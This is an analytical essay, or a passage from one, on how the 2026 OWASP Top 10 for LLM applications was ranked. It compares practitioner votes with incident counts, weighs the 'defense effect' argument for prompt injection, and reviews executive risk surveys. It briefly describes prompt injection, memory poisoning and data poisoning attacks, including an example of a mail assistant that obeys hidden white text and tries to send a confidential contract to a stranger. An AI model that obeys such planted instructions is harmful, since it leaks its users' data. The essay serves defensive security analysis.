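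Companies also fix some flaws quietly and never detect some attackers, according to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025). Public databases include only what someone publishes or volunteers, while the fuller evidence is often in developers' own logs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can combine these logs with detailed knowledge of their systems and tools.

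New laws will fill only part of the gap. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents for some systems but does not require authorities to pool or publish them. California's law covers only a few developers of the most advanced models and a narrow set of severe events.

Databases built from news coverage have a different bias. They miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares AI incidents with companies' disclosures to investors. For example, a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country with little English-language press may never make the news, while a shocking chatbot reply in the United States can go viral within hours.

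Collection methods also affect the totals. Mengesha and colleagues compared two public databases that probably draw on much the same news, and found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor. The AI Incident Database relies on submissions and human editors, and 123 named contributors supplied 84% of its submissions. The OECD uses language models to filter clusters of news articles, and it may count one event twice when related articles appear more than four days apart.

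One record can also cover many cases of harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two records for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The 2024 records described two cases. The researchers estimated that the 2025 records covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because some summarised problems across many users. A ranking by number of records would use 12 as the total for 2025.

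A rising count may not mean AI systems have become more dangerous. More people may be using them, or journalists may be paying more attention. Comparing entries within one year avoids some of these problems, but only if each risk is about equally likely to be noticed and reported, which is clearly not true of deepfakes and poisoned memories.

### Other collections sorted by OWASP entry

Shifat and colleagues provide the best independent comparison. They searched GitHub's advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for LLM-related terms, which gave 295. They removed those for unrelated software and sorted a random 100 of the remaining 260 by the 2025 OWASP entries. Because 37 advisories received more than one label, the counts add up to more than 100:

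| 2025 entry | Advisories |
|---|---|
| Supply Chain | 44 |
| Excessive Agency | 20 |
| Prompt Injection | 18 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 17 |
| Unbounded Consumption | 17 |
| Improper Output Handling | 12 |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 7 |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 1 |
| System Prompt Leakage | 0 |
| Misinformation | 0 |

Misinformation has no advisories here but ranks second in the incident ranking by Lambros and Wilson. GitHub advisories describe flaws in software packages, and a false answer is rarely a flaw that a package's maintainers can patch. Misinformation's rank therefore depends heavily on adding a source that covers harms. The choice of source probably also explains why Supply Chain leads, since a flaw in a shared package is a supply chain risk for everyone who installs it.

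The order has a Spearman's rho of 0.68 with the published 2026 list and 0.53 with the 2025 list. This agreement is moderate, but the middle of the order is uncertain because only one advisory separates Prompt Injection from the two entries below it. Allowing several labels per advisory also affects the counts. Ten of the 18 prompt injection advisories also involved excessive agency, and ten involved improper output handling. Lambros and Wilson's method puts each record under a single entry, so similar cases would count towards only one of the three.

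*GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset of 7,725 records, also uses the 2025 OWASP entries. It defines incidents very broadly, counting not only attacks and vulnerabilities but also laboratory demonstrations and one record for each attack type in two security-testing tools. Its counts therefore partly reflect what the toolmakers chose to test. However, the dataset marks how carefully each record has been vetted and has explicit rules for removing duplicates, which matter because one flaw can appear in CVE, GHSA and OSV at once. Lambros and Wilson describe no rules for removing duplicates from their corpus.

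The dataset is close in size to the OWASP corpus, draws on the same four sources and numbers its records in the same format. Neither project states a connection, but the two are too similar for a match between them to count as independent confirmation.

OWASP's own round-ups of incidents are much smaller. OWASP (2025) describes the series as semi-regular and not exhaustive. According to Claw Times, OWASP matched eight incidents to the LLM and agentic lists in its round-up for early 2026. Eight chosen cases can show what an entry looks like in practice, but they are far too few to rank ten entries.

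## Where votes and incidents disagree, and how the 2026 order was set

For the 2026 edition, OWASP had two rankings of the same twenty candidate risks, one from the votes of about 29 practitioners and one from the corrected incident counts. The rankings agree only weakly and place some of the best-known risks ten or more ranks apart. The published order depends on how much weight OWASP gave each ranking. How readers explain the gaps between the rankings affects how much they trust that order.

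### How weak the agreement is

Lambros and Wilson report a weighted kappa of 0.20 between the two rankings, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. The figure covers only 17 of the 20 candidates, because Data and Model Poisoning, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, and Unbounded Consumption have no usable incident rank. All three are on the published list, so the kappa covers only seven of its ten entries.

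The interval for kappa includes zero, which would mean the two rankings agree no better than chance, and also values that statisticians usually call moderate agreement. Lambros, writing for RockCyber, concludes that there is too little signal to tell which is true. The result does count against strong agreement, since a kappa of 0.7 or 0.8 is well outside the interval. The estimate of 0.20 doesn't prove that practitioners misjudge the risks or that incidents have confirmed the vote.

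Agreement is hard to judge on short lists. Two unrelated orders of 17 entries would reach a kappa of 0.20 or higher about one time in five, using the version of kappa that equals Spearman's rho. The interval also depends on the model's assumptions about the harm records being correct, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

Lambros and Wilson nevertheless call the expert ranking "robust" because it did not change when they used four other language models to sort the incidents or checked the sorting against the answer key. But practitioners' votes don't depend on how incidents are sorted, so these tests could only show that the incident ranking is stable.

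### The five largest gaps

For each of five candidates, the model gives a probability of more than 83% that the vote and the incidents place it in different thirds of the ranking. The ranges in brackets are the plausible ranks.

| Candidate | Rank in the vote | Rank by incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) |
| Persistent Memory Poisoning | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) |
| MCP Tool Interface Exploitation | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) |
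| Misinformation | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) |
| Weaponized LLM Abuse | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) |

The two ranges don't overlap for prompt injection and misinformation. They overlap slightly for the other three, so a modest error in the counts could close much of the gap.

Lambros and Wilson attribute the gaps for memory poisoning and tool interfaces to both threats being too new to show up much in public records. This is plausible, and if it is right, the counts should rise as more applications keep memories and connect to tools. If the counts are still near zero in two or three years, the better explanation may be that victims don't notice these attacks, or that the classifier files them under broader entries such as Supply Chain or Excessive Agency. The paper also argues that expert opinion should outweigh counts for threats this new, but the working group left both off the published ten.

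Weaponized LLM Abuse has the opposite problem, with 863 records but a low rank from voters. The count comes from a definition broad enough to include deepfakes, synthetic media and disinformation. Voters probably ranked it low because most such cases involve people misusing AI, which a developer can't fix by securing an application. A narrower definition could shrink the gap by counting fewer of the same incidents.

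The two rankings agree on some risks. Sensitive Information Disclosure is near the top of both, and three candidates that OWASP didn't list separately are near the bottom of both. Published accounts differ on where the agreement is clearest. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity named Excessive Agency. Invicti writes that disclosure is the one entry with full agreement, but later in the same article says agreement is clearest for Excessive Agency. Lambros and Wilson's examples of agreement include disclosure but not Excessive Agency.

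### The defence effect

According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP says prompt injection would miss the top ten if raw incidents alone decided the order. This is uncertain, because its plausible incident rank among the twenty candidates runs from fourth to 18th. OWASP kept prompt injection first and attributed the low count to what it calls the "defense effect". Teams work hard to stop injection, so few clean exploits reach a public database, and the count understates the risk.

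The explanation needs all of the following to be true:

- Attackers attempt prompt injection often.
- Developers put more effort into stopping it than into stopping most other risks.
- Their effort defeats most attempts.
- A defeated attempt leaves no public record.
- A list should rank a risk by how bad it would be without that effort.

The incident corpus can't confirm that attempts are common, because it contains only disclosed flaws and reported harms. Practitioners may well know from their own work that attackers keep trying, but then the evidence for the defence effect comes from the same people whose vote it is meant to justify.

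Developers work on prompt injection, but effort alone doesn't make a risk disappear from the incident databases. Companies have spent decades protecting confidential data, and Sensitive Information Disclosure still ranks near the top by incidents. OWASP would therefore have to show that the defences against injection work unusually well.

Several specialists say nearly the opposite. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OWASP's Ariel Fogel called prompt injection an "unresolved problem". Steve Wilson, the list's founder, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. He said the community had once wrongly thought of prompt injection as something like SQL injection, which careful developers can largely avoid.

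These statements don't quite refute the defence effect. Jason Soroko of Sectigo told ReversingLabs that every mitigation lowers the probability of success without bringing it to zero. A defence that stops 95% of attempts would still greatly reduce the number of incidents. Limits on what a fooled model can reach could also turn a successful injection into an event that nobody reports. The mail assistant might obey the white text and try to send the contract, but the approval step would stop it. Still, OWASP tells developers to assume that the model will be fooled, and it explains the low count partly by how well they prevent that. Both can be true only if most of the protection comes from outside the model or if the remaining successes are rare.

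Blocked attacks are only weakly linked to missing records, because most of the corpus consists of disclosed vulnerabilities, which researchers can report before any attacker uses them. More attention to a type of flaw often leads to more reports of it. Cross-site scripting, one of the oldest and best-known web flaws, still had 3,564 CVE records in MITRE's 2021 data. The defence effect would lower the number of vulnerability records only if developers shipped fewer products in which injection works, or fixed them before anyone published a report.

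Whether the list should ignore existing defences depends on what it is meant to measure. Risk managers distinguish inherent risk, the risk before any protection, from residual risk, the risk that remains afterwards. A team needs to know the inherent risk when deciding whether to keep paying for its defences, and a low incident count is no reason to stop. To decide where to spend more, it needs to know the residual risk. OWASP asked voters to judge importance, which they could have taken to mean either kind of risk.

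The defence effect could also be used to explain away any low count. Persistent memory poisoning has even fewer recorded incidents than prompt injection, but Lambros and Wilson attribute this to its newness rather than to good defences. Both explanations may be right, but each needs evidence other than the low count itself, or it is only a way of protecting the vote.

### Other reasons for the low count

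Lambros gives a different explanation in his RockCyber article, arguing that prompt injection fits CVE records badly. The count would then be low even if nobody defended against the attack. He attributes the kappa of 0.20 to the categories rather than the experts. Prompt injection can't always be a bad fit, since Shifat and colleagues found it in 18 of their 100 GitHub advisories. But they studied open-source packages, which have the version numbers that a CVE record needs and a company's own chatbot often lacks.

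A second possibility is that the classifier files injections under what they caused. The analysis put each record under a single entry, and the theft of the contract could as easily go under Sensitive Information Disclosure as under Prompt Injection. Eric describes OWASP's diagram as a path from entry points at the edge to impacts at the centre, so a long attack can fall under several entries. Sensitive Information Disclosure and Misinformation are both outcomes, and both rank near the top by incidents. Lambros and Wilson report that the base classifier puts too many records into these two entries and into attacks through images, video or audio.

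This effect could be large. Among the advisories that Shifat and colleagues sorted, 18 involved prompt injection, and ten of those also involved Excessive Agency. If each advisory could have only one label and all ten went to Excessive Agency, prompt injection would keep at most eight.

Correcting for precision and recall wouldn't fix this, because the answer key also gives each record one label. If the reviewer and the classifier both file an injection under disclosure, that label counts as correct. The 93% precision for Prompt Injection means that records with that label usually belong there, but it doesn't measure how many injections are filed under other labels.

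Keyword sampling could lower prompt injection's rank in a third way, by adding unrelated records to other entries. The method is unlikely to miss many prompt injection reports, since they would probably match the AI-related search terms that Lambros and Wilson used. It is more likely to pick up unrelated records, which the base classifier has to put under some entry because it has no "none of these" option.

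### What data on attempts would settle

The number of recorded prompt injections depends on how many attempts there are and how many survive each later step:

$$\text{records} = \text{attempts} \times \text{share that succeed} \times \text{share published} \times \text{share filed as injection}$$

The defence effect, missing database numbers and filing by consequence each reduce a different share. These invented figures show why the final count can't tell them apart:

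| What reduces the count | Attempts | Successes | Published | Filed as prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 10,000 | 4,000 | 800 | 640 |
| Strong defences | 10,000 | 500 | 100 | 80 |
| Few database numbers | 10,000 | 4,000 | 100 | 80 |
| Filing by consequence | 10,000 | 4,000 | 800 | 80 |

The last three rows all end with 80 records. Researchers could distinguish the row for strong defences from the other two using logs of attempts and successes, because it has 500 successes and the others have 4,000 each. To tell the other two apart, they would have to follow a sample of confirmed injections and see how many were recorded in a database, and under which label.

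Logs alone would undercount successful attacks. Lambros points out that a model following a planted instruction still gives a fluent and confident answer, which monitoring software treats as normal. Companies could estimate how much they miss by planting a known number of harmless test attacks and counting how many their monitoring catches.

The defence effect would gain support if attempts were frequent but few succeeded in well-protected applications, while many more succeeded in similar applications with weaker protection. Similar success rates in both would weaken the case for it. To justify first place, OWASP would also need comparable figures for other entries, since defences must be preventing some data leaks and supply chain attacks too.

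### Misinformation

The gap between votes and incidents is widest for misinformation, where the model's estimated probability that the two rankings disagree is 99%. In a passage that Invicti quotes, OWASP argues that a wrong answer can now turn into a wrong action, and that this happens more often than voters assume. Mend.io (2026), which sells application security tools, makes a stronger claim in its own *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*. It says practitioners are used to looking for attackers, but the most expensive failures in the incident record don't involve one.

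The incident ranking can't support the claim about expense, because it measures how often incidents happen, not what they cost. The claim about attackers also fits the records poorly. Lambros and Wilson attribute the high rank to the many records of deepfakes and AI-generated disinformation in the harm database. People make political deepfakes deliberately, and doing so requires neither a model error nor an automated workflow. If most of the records are of this kind, they are poor evidence that companies' agents are acting on false answers.

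The count is also uncertain, because a deepfake could fit two other categories and the correction for harm records depends on an assumed recall. Lambros and Wilson warn that the 99% measures disagreement between the two rankings, not how far voters have underrated the risk.

Voters may also know that false answers are common and still rank them low, because they don't consider dealing with them a security team's job. The ballot asked about importance on a list of security risks, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that voters think a failure is rare. OWASP could check this by asking voters separate questions about how often a failure happens, how much harm it does and whether it belongs on the list.

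A researcher could partly check the incident side by sorting the published records filed under misinformation into deliberate deception, false answers that misled a person, and false answers that software acted on. OWASP's argument applies most directly to the last group. If that group is small, the 2026 incident data wouldn't support a higher rank for misinformation, though it may still deserve one in future.

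Whether a wrong answer counts as a security risk when no attacker is involved depends partly on the definition of security. Security specialists usually aim to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems and data, and accidents can damage all three. Invicti gives the example of an assistant that invents a vulnerability and files an urgent ticket, which takes up three hours of an engineer's time. If the same assistant could change production systems, it might try to fix something that was already working. Accidents can also give attackers an opening. If a coding assistant keeps recommending a software package that doesn't exist, somebody can publish malware under that name.

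The argument against this definition is that it could cover every software error. A chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours has a quality problem, and calling it a security incident would overwhelm the security team with reports it can do little about. The remedies also differ from those for security problems, since developers reduce false answers mainly by testing and by checking answers against reliable sources.

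OWASP already accepts accidents in other entries. Infosecurity Magazine's summary of Excessive Agency includes damage from unexpected or ambiguous output, and an agent stuck in a loop can cause Unbounded Consumption without any attacker. It would be inconsistent to exclude misinformation only because nobody intended the harm. A reasonable boundary is whether the application lets the answer affect something that security controls are supposed to protect. That would include the assistant that edits production systems but exclude the one that gives the wrong opening hours. It would also exclude many deepfakes, including some that probably helped to raise the entry's rank.

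### How the blend works

The 2026 list gives the vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter. Lambros and Wilson describe the calculation as repeated draws.

Each draw starts with one plausible set of incident rates and one plausible expert ranking. The program puts both on a common scale by converting them to z-scores, which measure how far a value lies from the average in units of the typical spread (the standard deviation). If the average incident rate is 4 and the standard deviation is 2, an entry with a rate of 8 gets a z-score of (8 − 4)/2 = 2. Expert ranks go through the same conversion, arranged so that a better rank gives a higher score. The blended score is then

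$$\text{score} = 0.75 \times z_{\text{vote}} + 0.25 \times z_{\text{incidents}}$$

For the three entries without a usable incident rank, the score is the vote's z-score alone. In each of 16,000 draws, the program sorts the entries by score and records their positions. An entry that comes first in 12,000 draws has a 75% chance of being first, given the data, the assumptions and the chosen weights.

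In this invented example, practitioners favour entry P, and entry Q has many more incidents:

| | Vote z-score | Incident z-score | Score at 75/25 | Score at 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry P | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Entry Q | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

P wins when the vote has 75% of the weight, and Q wins when it has 50%. They tie at 62.5%, so any lower weight for the vote puts Q ahead on the same evidence.

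The next table gives a rough test on real figures by averaging the median ranks, out of twenty, of the five candidates with the largest gaps. A lower number means a higher rank. This method is simpler than Lambros and Wilson's calculation because it ignores the uncertainty and the size of the differences between incident rates.

| Candidate | Average rank at 75/25 | Average rank at 50/50 |
|---|---|---|
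| Prompt Injection | 3.75 | 6.5 |
| Persistent Memory Poisoning | 7 | 10 |
| MCP Tool Interface Exploitation | 9.25 | 11.5 |
| Misinformation | 10.25 | 7.5 |
| Weaponized LLM Abuse | 14.75 | 12.5 |

If the vote and the incident data had equal weight, misinformation would move above both of the new agent-related risks, to one place below prompt injection. It would overtake prompt injection if the vote's weight fell below about 45%. Sensitive Information Disclosure, which is near the top of both rankings, would almost certainly be first with equal weights.

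Although incidents carry only a quarter of the weight, one very common risk could gain almost as much from them as the top-voted risk gains from the vote. With twenty entries, the top rank in the vote has a z-score of about 1.65, which contributes 1.24 to the blended score. Incident rates, unlike ranks, aren't evenly spaced, so if one entry's rate were far above all the others, its z-score could be as high as about 4.4, which would contribute 1.09.

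In practice this seems to have changed little. Lambros and Wilson also tried a version that uses only ranks, and its order had a Kendall's tau of about 0.87 with the main one. For ten entries, that means the two versions ordered about three of the 45 pairs differently.

### Three tiers and ten numbers

The 16,000 draws don't separate all ten entries. Lambros and Wilson therefore report three tiers:

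| Tier | Entries | Result of the draws |
|---|---|---|
| Leading pair | Prompt Injection, Sensitive Information Disclosure | In the top three in 99% and 95% of draws respectively |
| Middle band | Excessive Agency, Supply Chain, Data and Model Poisoning | Ranges overlap |
| Tail | Unbounded Consumption, then Misinformation, Hidden Context Exposure, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, and Improper Output Handling | Unbounded Consumption reaches the top five in about a third of draws, each of the others in fewer than one in twenty |

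The main method puts prompt injection first, but the version based on ranks alone puts disclosure first, so the paper does not name a top risk. Prompt injection is number one in the published list, but the analysis behind the list does not support citing it as the clear number one.

Excessive Agency's rise from sixth to third was the most widely reported change. The analysis supports its move into the middle band, but its place at the top of that band is less certain. Unbounded Consumption rose four places entirely because of the vote, so its new rank is not evidence that such incidents have become more common.

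OWASP numbered the last four entries from seventh to tenth, although the draws did not establish an order among them. Lambros and Wilson call this a difference in presentation. That is fair for a reader who looks only at the tiers, but a buyer who sees "LLM10" on a supplier's questionnaire will naturally assume it is the least serious of the ten.

Lambros and Wilson lead the official list, but they wrote the paper as two members of its working group and say it neither sets nor supersedes the official ranking. They ran the analysis before OWASP released the list in August 2026, and by "the 2026 list" they mean the working group's ranking at that stage. According to ReversingLabs and Invicti, the official document uses the same incident totals and the same 75/25 split, and ReversingLabs reports that the list's leaders say this split determines every final rank. The official order therefore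 comes from the kind of blend the paper describes, and it fits the paper's tiers. But Lambros and Wilson don't say that OWASP copied its final numbers from their draws, and they don't explain how it ordered the tail.

### The case for three-quarters

Lambros and Wilson defend giving the vote 75% of the weight mainly on the grounds that the list is meant to express a consensus of practitioners, so practitioners should lead. They add that the incident data cover only what reaches public databases, miss some risks more than others, and agree only weakly with the vote. According to ReversingLabs, the official document similarly warns that a single noisy year of data could wrongly override collective judgement. The 25% weight for incidents is supposed to be enough to move an entry by a tier when the gap between votes and incidents is large, but not enough to rewrite the list.

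The argument from tradition is sound but limited: a list that OWASP presents as community consensus would no longer be one if incident counts dominated it. The argument from weak agreement is much less convincing, because disagreement between two measures doesn't show which one is wrong. The incident data have serious faults, but weak agreement is equally a reason to doubt the vote, which came from about 29 people who may have anchored on the previous list.

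These reasons would support a weight of 65% or 85% just as well as 75%. The paper's robustness checks vary the classifier and the blending method, but not the weights. A table of the order at several weights would show which ranks depend on this choice.

A single weight also gives good and bad measurements the same influence. The classifier was right about 93% of the records it labelled as prompt injection but only 31% of those it labelled as hidden context exposure, yet the incident rank counts for a quarter in both cases. OWASP already lowers the weight to zero for three entries with unusable data. It could also give more weight to incident ranks with narrow ranges. That would be harder to explain, and it would only help if the ranges reflected the real uncertainty, which is doubtful for misinformation.

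The deeper objection is that the two rankings shouldn't be averaged at all. Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer, told ReversingLabs that the vote shows what practitioners worry about and the incidents show what has caused harm. An average doesn't estimate either one well. Misinformation was 13th in the vote and second by incidents, and its published rank of seventh hides that disagreement. Lambros and Wilson themselves write that reading the mismatches is more useful than "averaging them away". OWASP could print both ranks beside each entry, much as MITRE publishes its list of exploited weaknesses separately from its Top 25. But many users want a single order, and if OWASP didn't supply one, they would probably make their own less carefully.

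### How practitioners received the new order

Akamai, which sells a firewall for AI applications, called the list "more evolution than revolution" because most of the risks were familiar and had changed mainly in priority and framing. The ten names support that view, but the use of incident data was new. Wilson told ReversingLabs that, for the first time in three years, the project had enough data to influence its decisions.

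Most of the specialists who commented accepted Excessive Agency's rise. Jeremy London of Keeper Security attributed it to the spread of agents that have persistent memory, access to files and permission to complete several steps on their own. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, was sceptical, arguing that a system can find and repair its own weaknesses only if it has enough freedom to act, and that "the cure for excessive agency is more agency", directed at the right thing. He also doubted that security teams can approve an agent's behaviour in advance when that behaviour is generated anew on each run.

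Maccherone's argument is more about how to address the risk than where to rank it. An agent may need broad permissions to repair itself, but those same permissions can make it dangerous. The practical question is whether faster detection and repair can prevent irreversible damage. They might limit the harm from a bad code change, but they can't recall a contract the assistant has already sent to a stranger.

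Patel warned readers not to conclude that Improper Output Handling had become safer when it fell from fifth to tenth, saying it dropped "because everything above it got more urgent". He is right that a rank can fall while the risk stays the same or grows. But neither the vote nor the incident ranking measures absolute urgency, so neither his explanation nor the one he rejects has been tested. Invicti called misinformation's rise of two places "probably still conservative". That follows if the incident rank is reliable, but the rank depends on deepfakes, which is a strong reason to doubt it.

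The advice to limit what a fooled model can do drew more agreement than any single rank. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth said he would spend less on hardening a model's inputs and more on restricting what it can reach, so that an attack exposes one record instead of a whole database. FusionAuth sells identity and access software, and Mend.io, which concluded that companies need independent verification, sells verification tools. These commercial interests don't make the advice wrong, and much of it, such as narrow permissions and short-lived credentials, is ordinary security practice that predates language models.

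In his RockCyber article, Lambros considers published rankings a poor basis for dividing a budget and would spend first where the vote and the incidents agree. Taken literally, that puts Sensitive Information Disclosure ahead of prompt injection, the top entry on the list he helps to lead. The conflict is smaller in practice because he also recommends limiting what a model can reach, which reduces the damage from both. He would then adjust these priorities to a company's own exposure data, which he trusts more than any published ranking.

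## What executives and security staff rank first in surveys

Opinion surveys reach many more people, including executives who approve security budgets, than the 29 or so practitioners who voted on the 2026 OWASP LLM list. When asked specifically about AI, respondents tend to rank data leaks or inaccurate output first. Prompt injection, OWASP's top entry, appears in none of the results below, and where surveyors published the full list of answer choices, it was not among them.

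### How answers become a ranking

A survey firm asks a sample of people the same question, gives them a fixed set of answers, and ranks the answers by the share of people who chose each one.

The answers a survey offers can determine which risk ranks first. Suppose a firm asks 100 security managers which AI risk worries them most, and 40 of them worry most about agents with too many permissions. The questionnaire lists data leakage but not agent permissions, so many of the 40 pick data leakage, because an agent with too many permissions might send files to a stranger.

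| Biggest worry | If the firm offers excessive agency | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive agency | 40 | – |
| Data leakage | 30 | 55 |
| Prompt injection | 20 | 30 |
| Misinformation | 10 | 15 |

The firm could truthfully report that 55% of managers chose data leakage, even though it is the biggest worry of only 30%. An "other" box would help a little, but few people write in an answer when a listed one is close enough.

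A survey's ranking also depends on how many answers each person may choose. Suppose 40 out of 100 people put fraud first, the other 60 put other risks first, and all 100 put data leaks second. If each person may choose only one answer, fraud gets 40% and data leaks get 0%. If each may choose two, fraud still gets 40% but data leaks get 100%.

### Data leaks and attackers who use AI

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), written with the consultancy Accenture, draws on a survey of 804 qualified respondents from 92 countries, including 316 chief information security officers (CISOs) and 105 chief executives. The survey ran from 25 August to 1 October 2025. When respondents were asked "Which cybersecurity issues related to generative AI concern you the most?", data leaks came first with 34%, followed by the "advancement of adversarial capabilities" (attackers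 using AI for phishing, malware and deepfakes) with 29%.

The chief executives gave the same top two answers. The last column below shows whether each of the Forum's six answers concerns AI systems themselves or attacks that use AI.

| Answer | Chief executives | Kind of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Data leaks | 30% | AI systems |
| Advancement of adversarial capabilities | 28% | Attacks with AI |
| Technical security of the AI systems themselves | 15% | AI systems |
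| Increased complexity of security governance | 13% | Neither |
| Legal concerns of intellectual property and liability | 9% | Neither |
| Software supply chain and code development risks | 6% | AI systems |

The three answers about AI systems add up to 51%, compared with 28% for attacks that use AI. The Forum split the first kind of risk into three answers but gave the second only one, which makes their totals look much closer than they would if each had a single answer.

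The distinction matters when comparing these surveys with OWASP's LLM list, which covers weaknesses in applications that a company builds or runs. A criminal who uses a chatbot to write better phishing emails can attack a company that has no AI. The closest entry OWASP considered, Weaponized LLM Abuse, did not make the published list.

Even with a random sample, the order of the top two would be uncertain. When each of n people chooses one answer, the 95% margin of error for the gap between two shares is

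$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1+p_2-(p_1-p_2)^2}{n}}$$

Among all 804 respondents, data leaks lead by five percentage points, slightly less than the margin of error on that lead, which is about 5.5 points. Among the 105 chief executives, data leaks lead by two points, or roughly two people, and the margin of error is about 15 points. The Forum doesn't describe a random sample, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

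A year earlier, attackers' capabilities led data exposure by 47% to 22%. The World Economic Forum interprets the reversal as a shift of attention from AI as a weapon to the exposure of sensitive data through generative and agentic systems. The 18-point fall in the share for attackers' capabilities is unlikely to be due to chance in a sample of this size, though a change in who responded could explain some of it.

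The part about agents goes beyond the answer people chose, "exposure of personal data through genAI", which mentions neither agents nor company secrets. An executive who fears that a mail assistant will forward a contract could reasonably have chosen data leaks, technical security or even governance. The answer also covers staff who paste customer records into a public chatbot, which is only partly what OWASP means by Sensitive Information Disclosure.

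### AI among other business risks

The Forum's respondents also ranked seven cyber risks to their organisations, including "AI vulnerabilities". Chief executives put AI vulnerabilities second, after fraud and phishing. CISOs ranked them below ransomware, supply chain disruption and the exploitation of software vulnerabilities. The Forum suggests that chief executives are thinking about financial losses and new threats, while CISOs concentrate on keeping operations running. CISOs may also count many AI flaws as software vulnerabilities, which was a separate answer in the survey.

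In a different question, the Forum asked whether each of the seven risks had increased, decreased or stayed the same over the past year, and 87% said AI vulnerabilities had increased. The Forum reported this as 87% identifying AI vulnerabilities as "the fastest-growing cyber risk", but it hadn't asked how fast each risk was growing. Even if everyone thought AI vulnerabilities had grown slightly and ransomware had doubled, 100% could still say AI vulnerabilities had increased.

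The two results are compatible. If all 804 people answered, at most about 105 did not see an increase in AI vulnerabilities. Even if all of those were CISOs, at least about two-thirds of the 316 CISOs must have seen an increase. Many CISOs evidently believe that AI risk is rising but worry more about something else.

The Forum also suggests that resilient organisations are more attuned to new technology, since chief executives of "highly resilient" organisations ranked AI vulnerabilities first, while those of insufficiently resilient ones ranked them fourth. It doesn't give the size of either group, but the percentages it reports for them elsewhere are what groups of 27 and 16 people would produce. In groups that small, one or two different answers could change the order.

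The insurer Allianz Commercial surveyed 3,338 people in 97 countries and territories in October and November 2025 for its *Allianz Risk Barometer* (2026). Respondents included customers, brokers, trade bodies and Allianz's own underwriters and claims experts. Each person chose an industry they knew well and named up to three risks they considered most important.

| Risk | 2026 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
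| Cyber incidents | 42% (1st) | 38% (1st) |
| Artificial intelligence | 32% (2nd) | 10% (10th) |
| Business interruption | 29% (3rd) | 31% (2nd) |
| Changes in legislation and regulation | 26% (4th) | 25% (4th) |
| Natural catastrophes | 21% (5th) | 29% (3rd) |
| Climate change | 19% (6th) | 19% (5th) |

The 32% for AI in Allianz's survey isn't comparable with the 34% for data leaks in the Forum's, because Allianz let people choose three answers. Climate change fell a place in Allianz's ranking even though its share was the same as in 2025.

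AI made the biggest jump of any risk, but Allianz had changed the category's name. Allianz Commercial notes in its account of the method that the 2025 category was "New technologies (e.g., risk impact of artificial intelligence)". In 2026 it became "Artificial intelligence", with implementation challenges, liability and misinformation as examples. A respondent scanning a list of twenty risks for AI would find the new name much more quickly, although the old category, taken literally, was broader and should have attracted more votes.

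Nobody knows how much of the 22-point rise comes from the new name. Part of it surely reflects a real increase in concern, since AI use spread quickly during 2025. Allianz could have measured the name's effect by showing half of its respondents the old name and half the new one.

The categories "AI vulnerabilities" and "artificial intelligence" are too broad to show a security team which weakness to fix. Allianz's category is especially broad. Allianz Commercial's *Allianz Risk Barometer 2026* (2026), an article about the AI result, lists system failures, breaches of new regulations and brand damage among the concerns behind that result. A company could rank AI second because it fears a discrimination lawsuit, without having thought about attackers.

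### Relevant risks and risks that companies act on

McKinsey, the management consultancy, divides AI risk into more specific categories. Its *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) covers about 500 organisations, and the respondents were responsible for, or had expertise in, AI governance, risk management or AI investment. In December 2025 and January 2026, 74% of respondents identified inaccuracy as a highly relevant risk and 72% identified cybersecurity, a difference of about ten people.

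McKinsey's "inaccuracy" is close to OWASP's "Misinformation." Misinformation did much worse in the practitioners' vote, perhaps because OWASP asked about security risks and McKinsey asked about AI risk in general. "Cybersecurity" could include nearly all of the OWASP ten, as well as attacks carried out with AI.

KPMG's survey has a similar problem. Cybersecurity Dive reports that 44% of respondents named cybersecurity and employee misuse as their most serious problems. These call for different remedies, such as restricting an agent's permissions and training staff, but readers can't tell from a combined figure which problem respondents had in mind.

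For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) conducted a McKinsey survey of 1,719 participants from 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June 2026. They asked participants whose organisations used AI which risks those organisations were working to mitigate. The answers are not a ranking of concern, since a company may fear a risk and do nothing about it, or address one it hardly fears because a regulator insists.

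The 15 risks they offered are still more useful than a single AI category. Two cover attacks that use AI, one through social engineering and the other through technical vulnerabilities. Another, "unauthorized or unintended action", matches Excessive Agency fairly well, an option that neither the Forum nor Allianz offered. The 92 respondents whose companies gained most financially from AI were much more likely than others to report work on unintended actions and on AI-driven exploitation of vulnerabilities. These companies also use agents more widely, so they have more to protect.

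### When poisoning was the main fear

Before chatbots became common, practitioners gave a different answer. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed staff at 28 organisations about attacks on machine learning. More of them named data poisoning than any other attack as the one that would affect them most. The researchers thought this might partly reflect the fame of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users manipulated into posting abuse in 2016. The availability of a memorable example may therefore have influenced this answer too. Twenty-five of the 28 organisations said they lacked the right tools to protect their systems.

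Kathrin Grosse and colleagues followed with a survey of 139 practitioners, first released in 2022. Respondents' concerns included unreliable decisions, leaks of business information and bias that an attacker might introduce into a model. A company that trains a fraud detector on its customers' transactions has good reason to worry about all three, and about data tampering.

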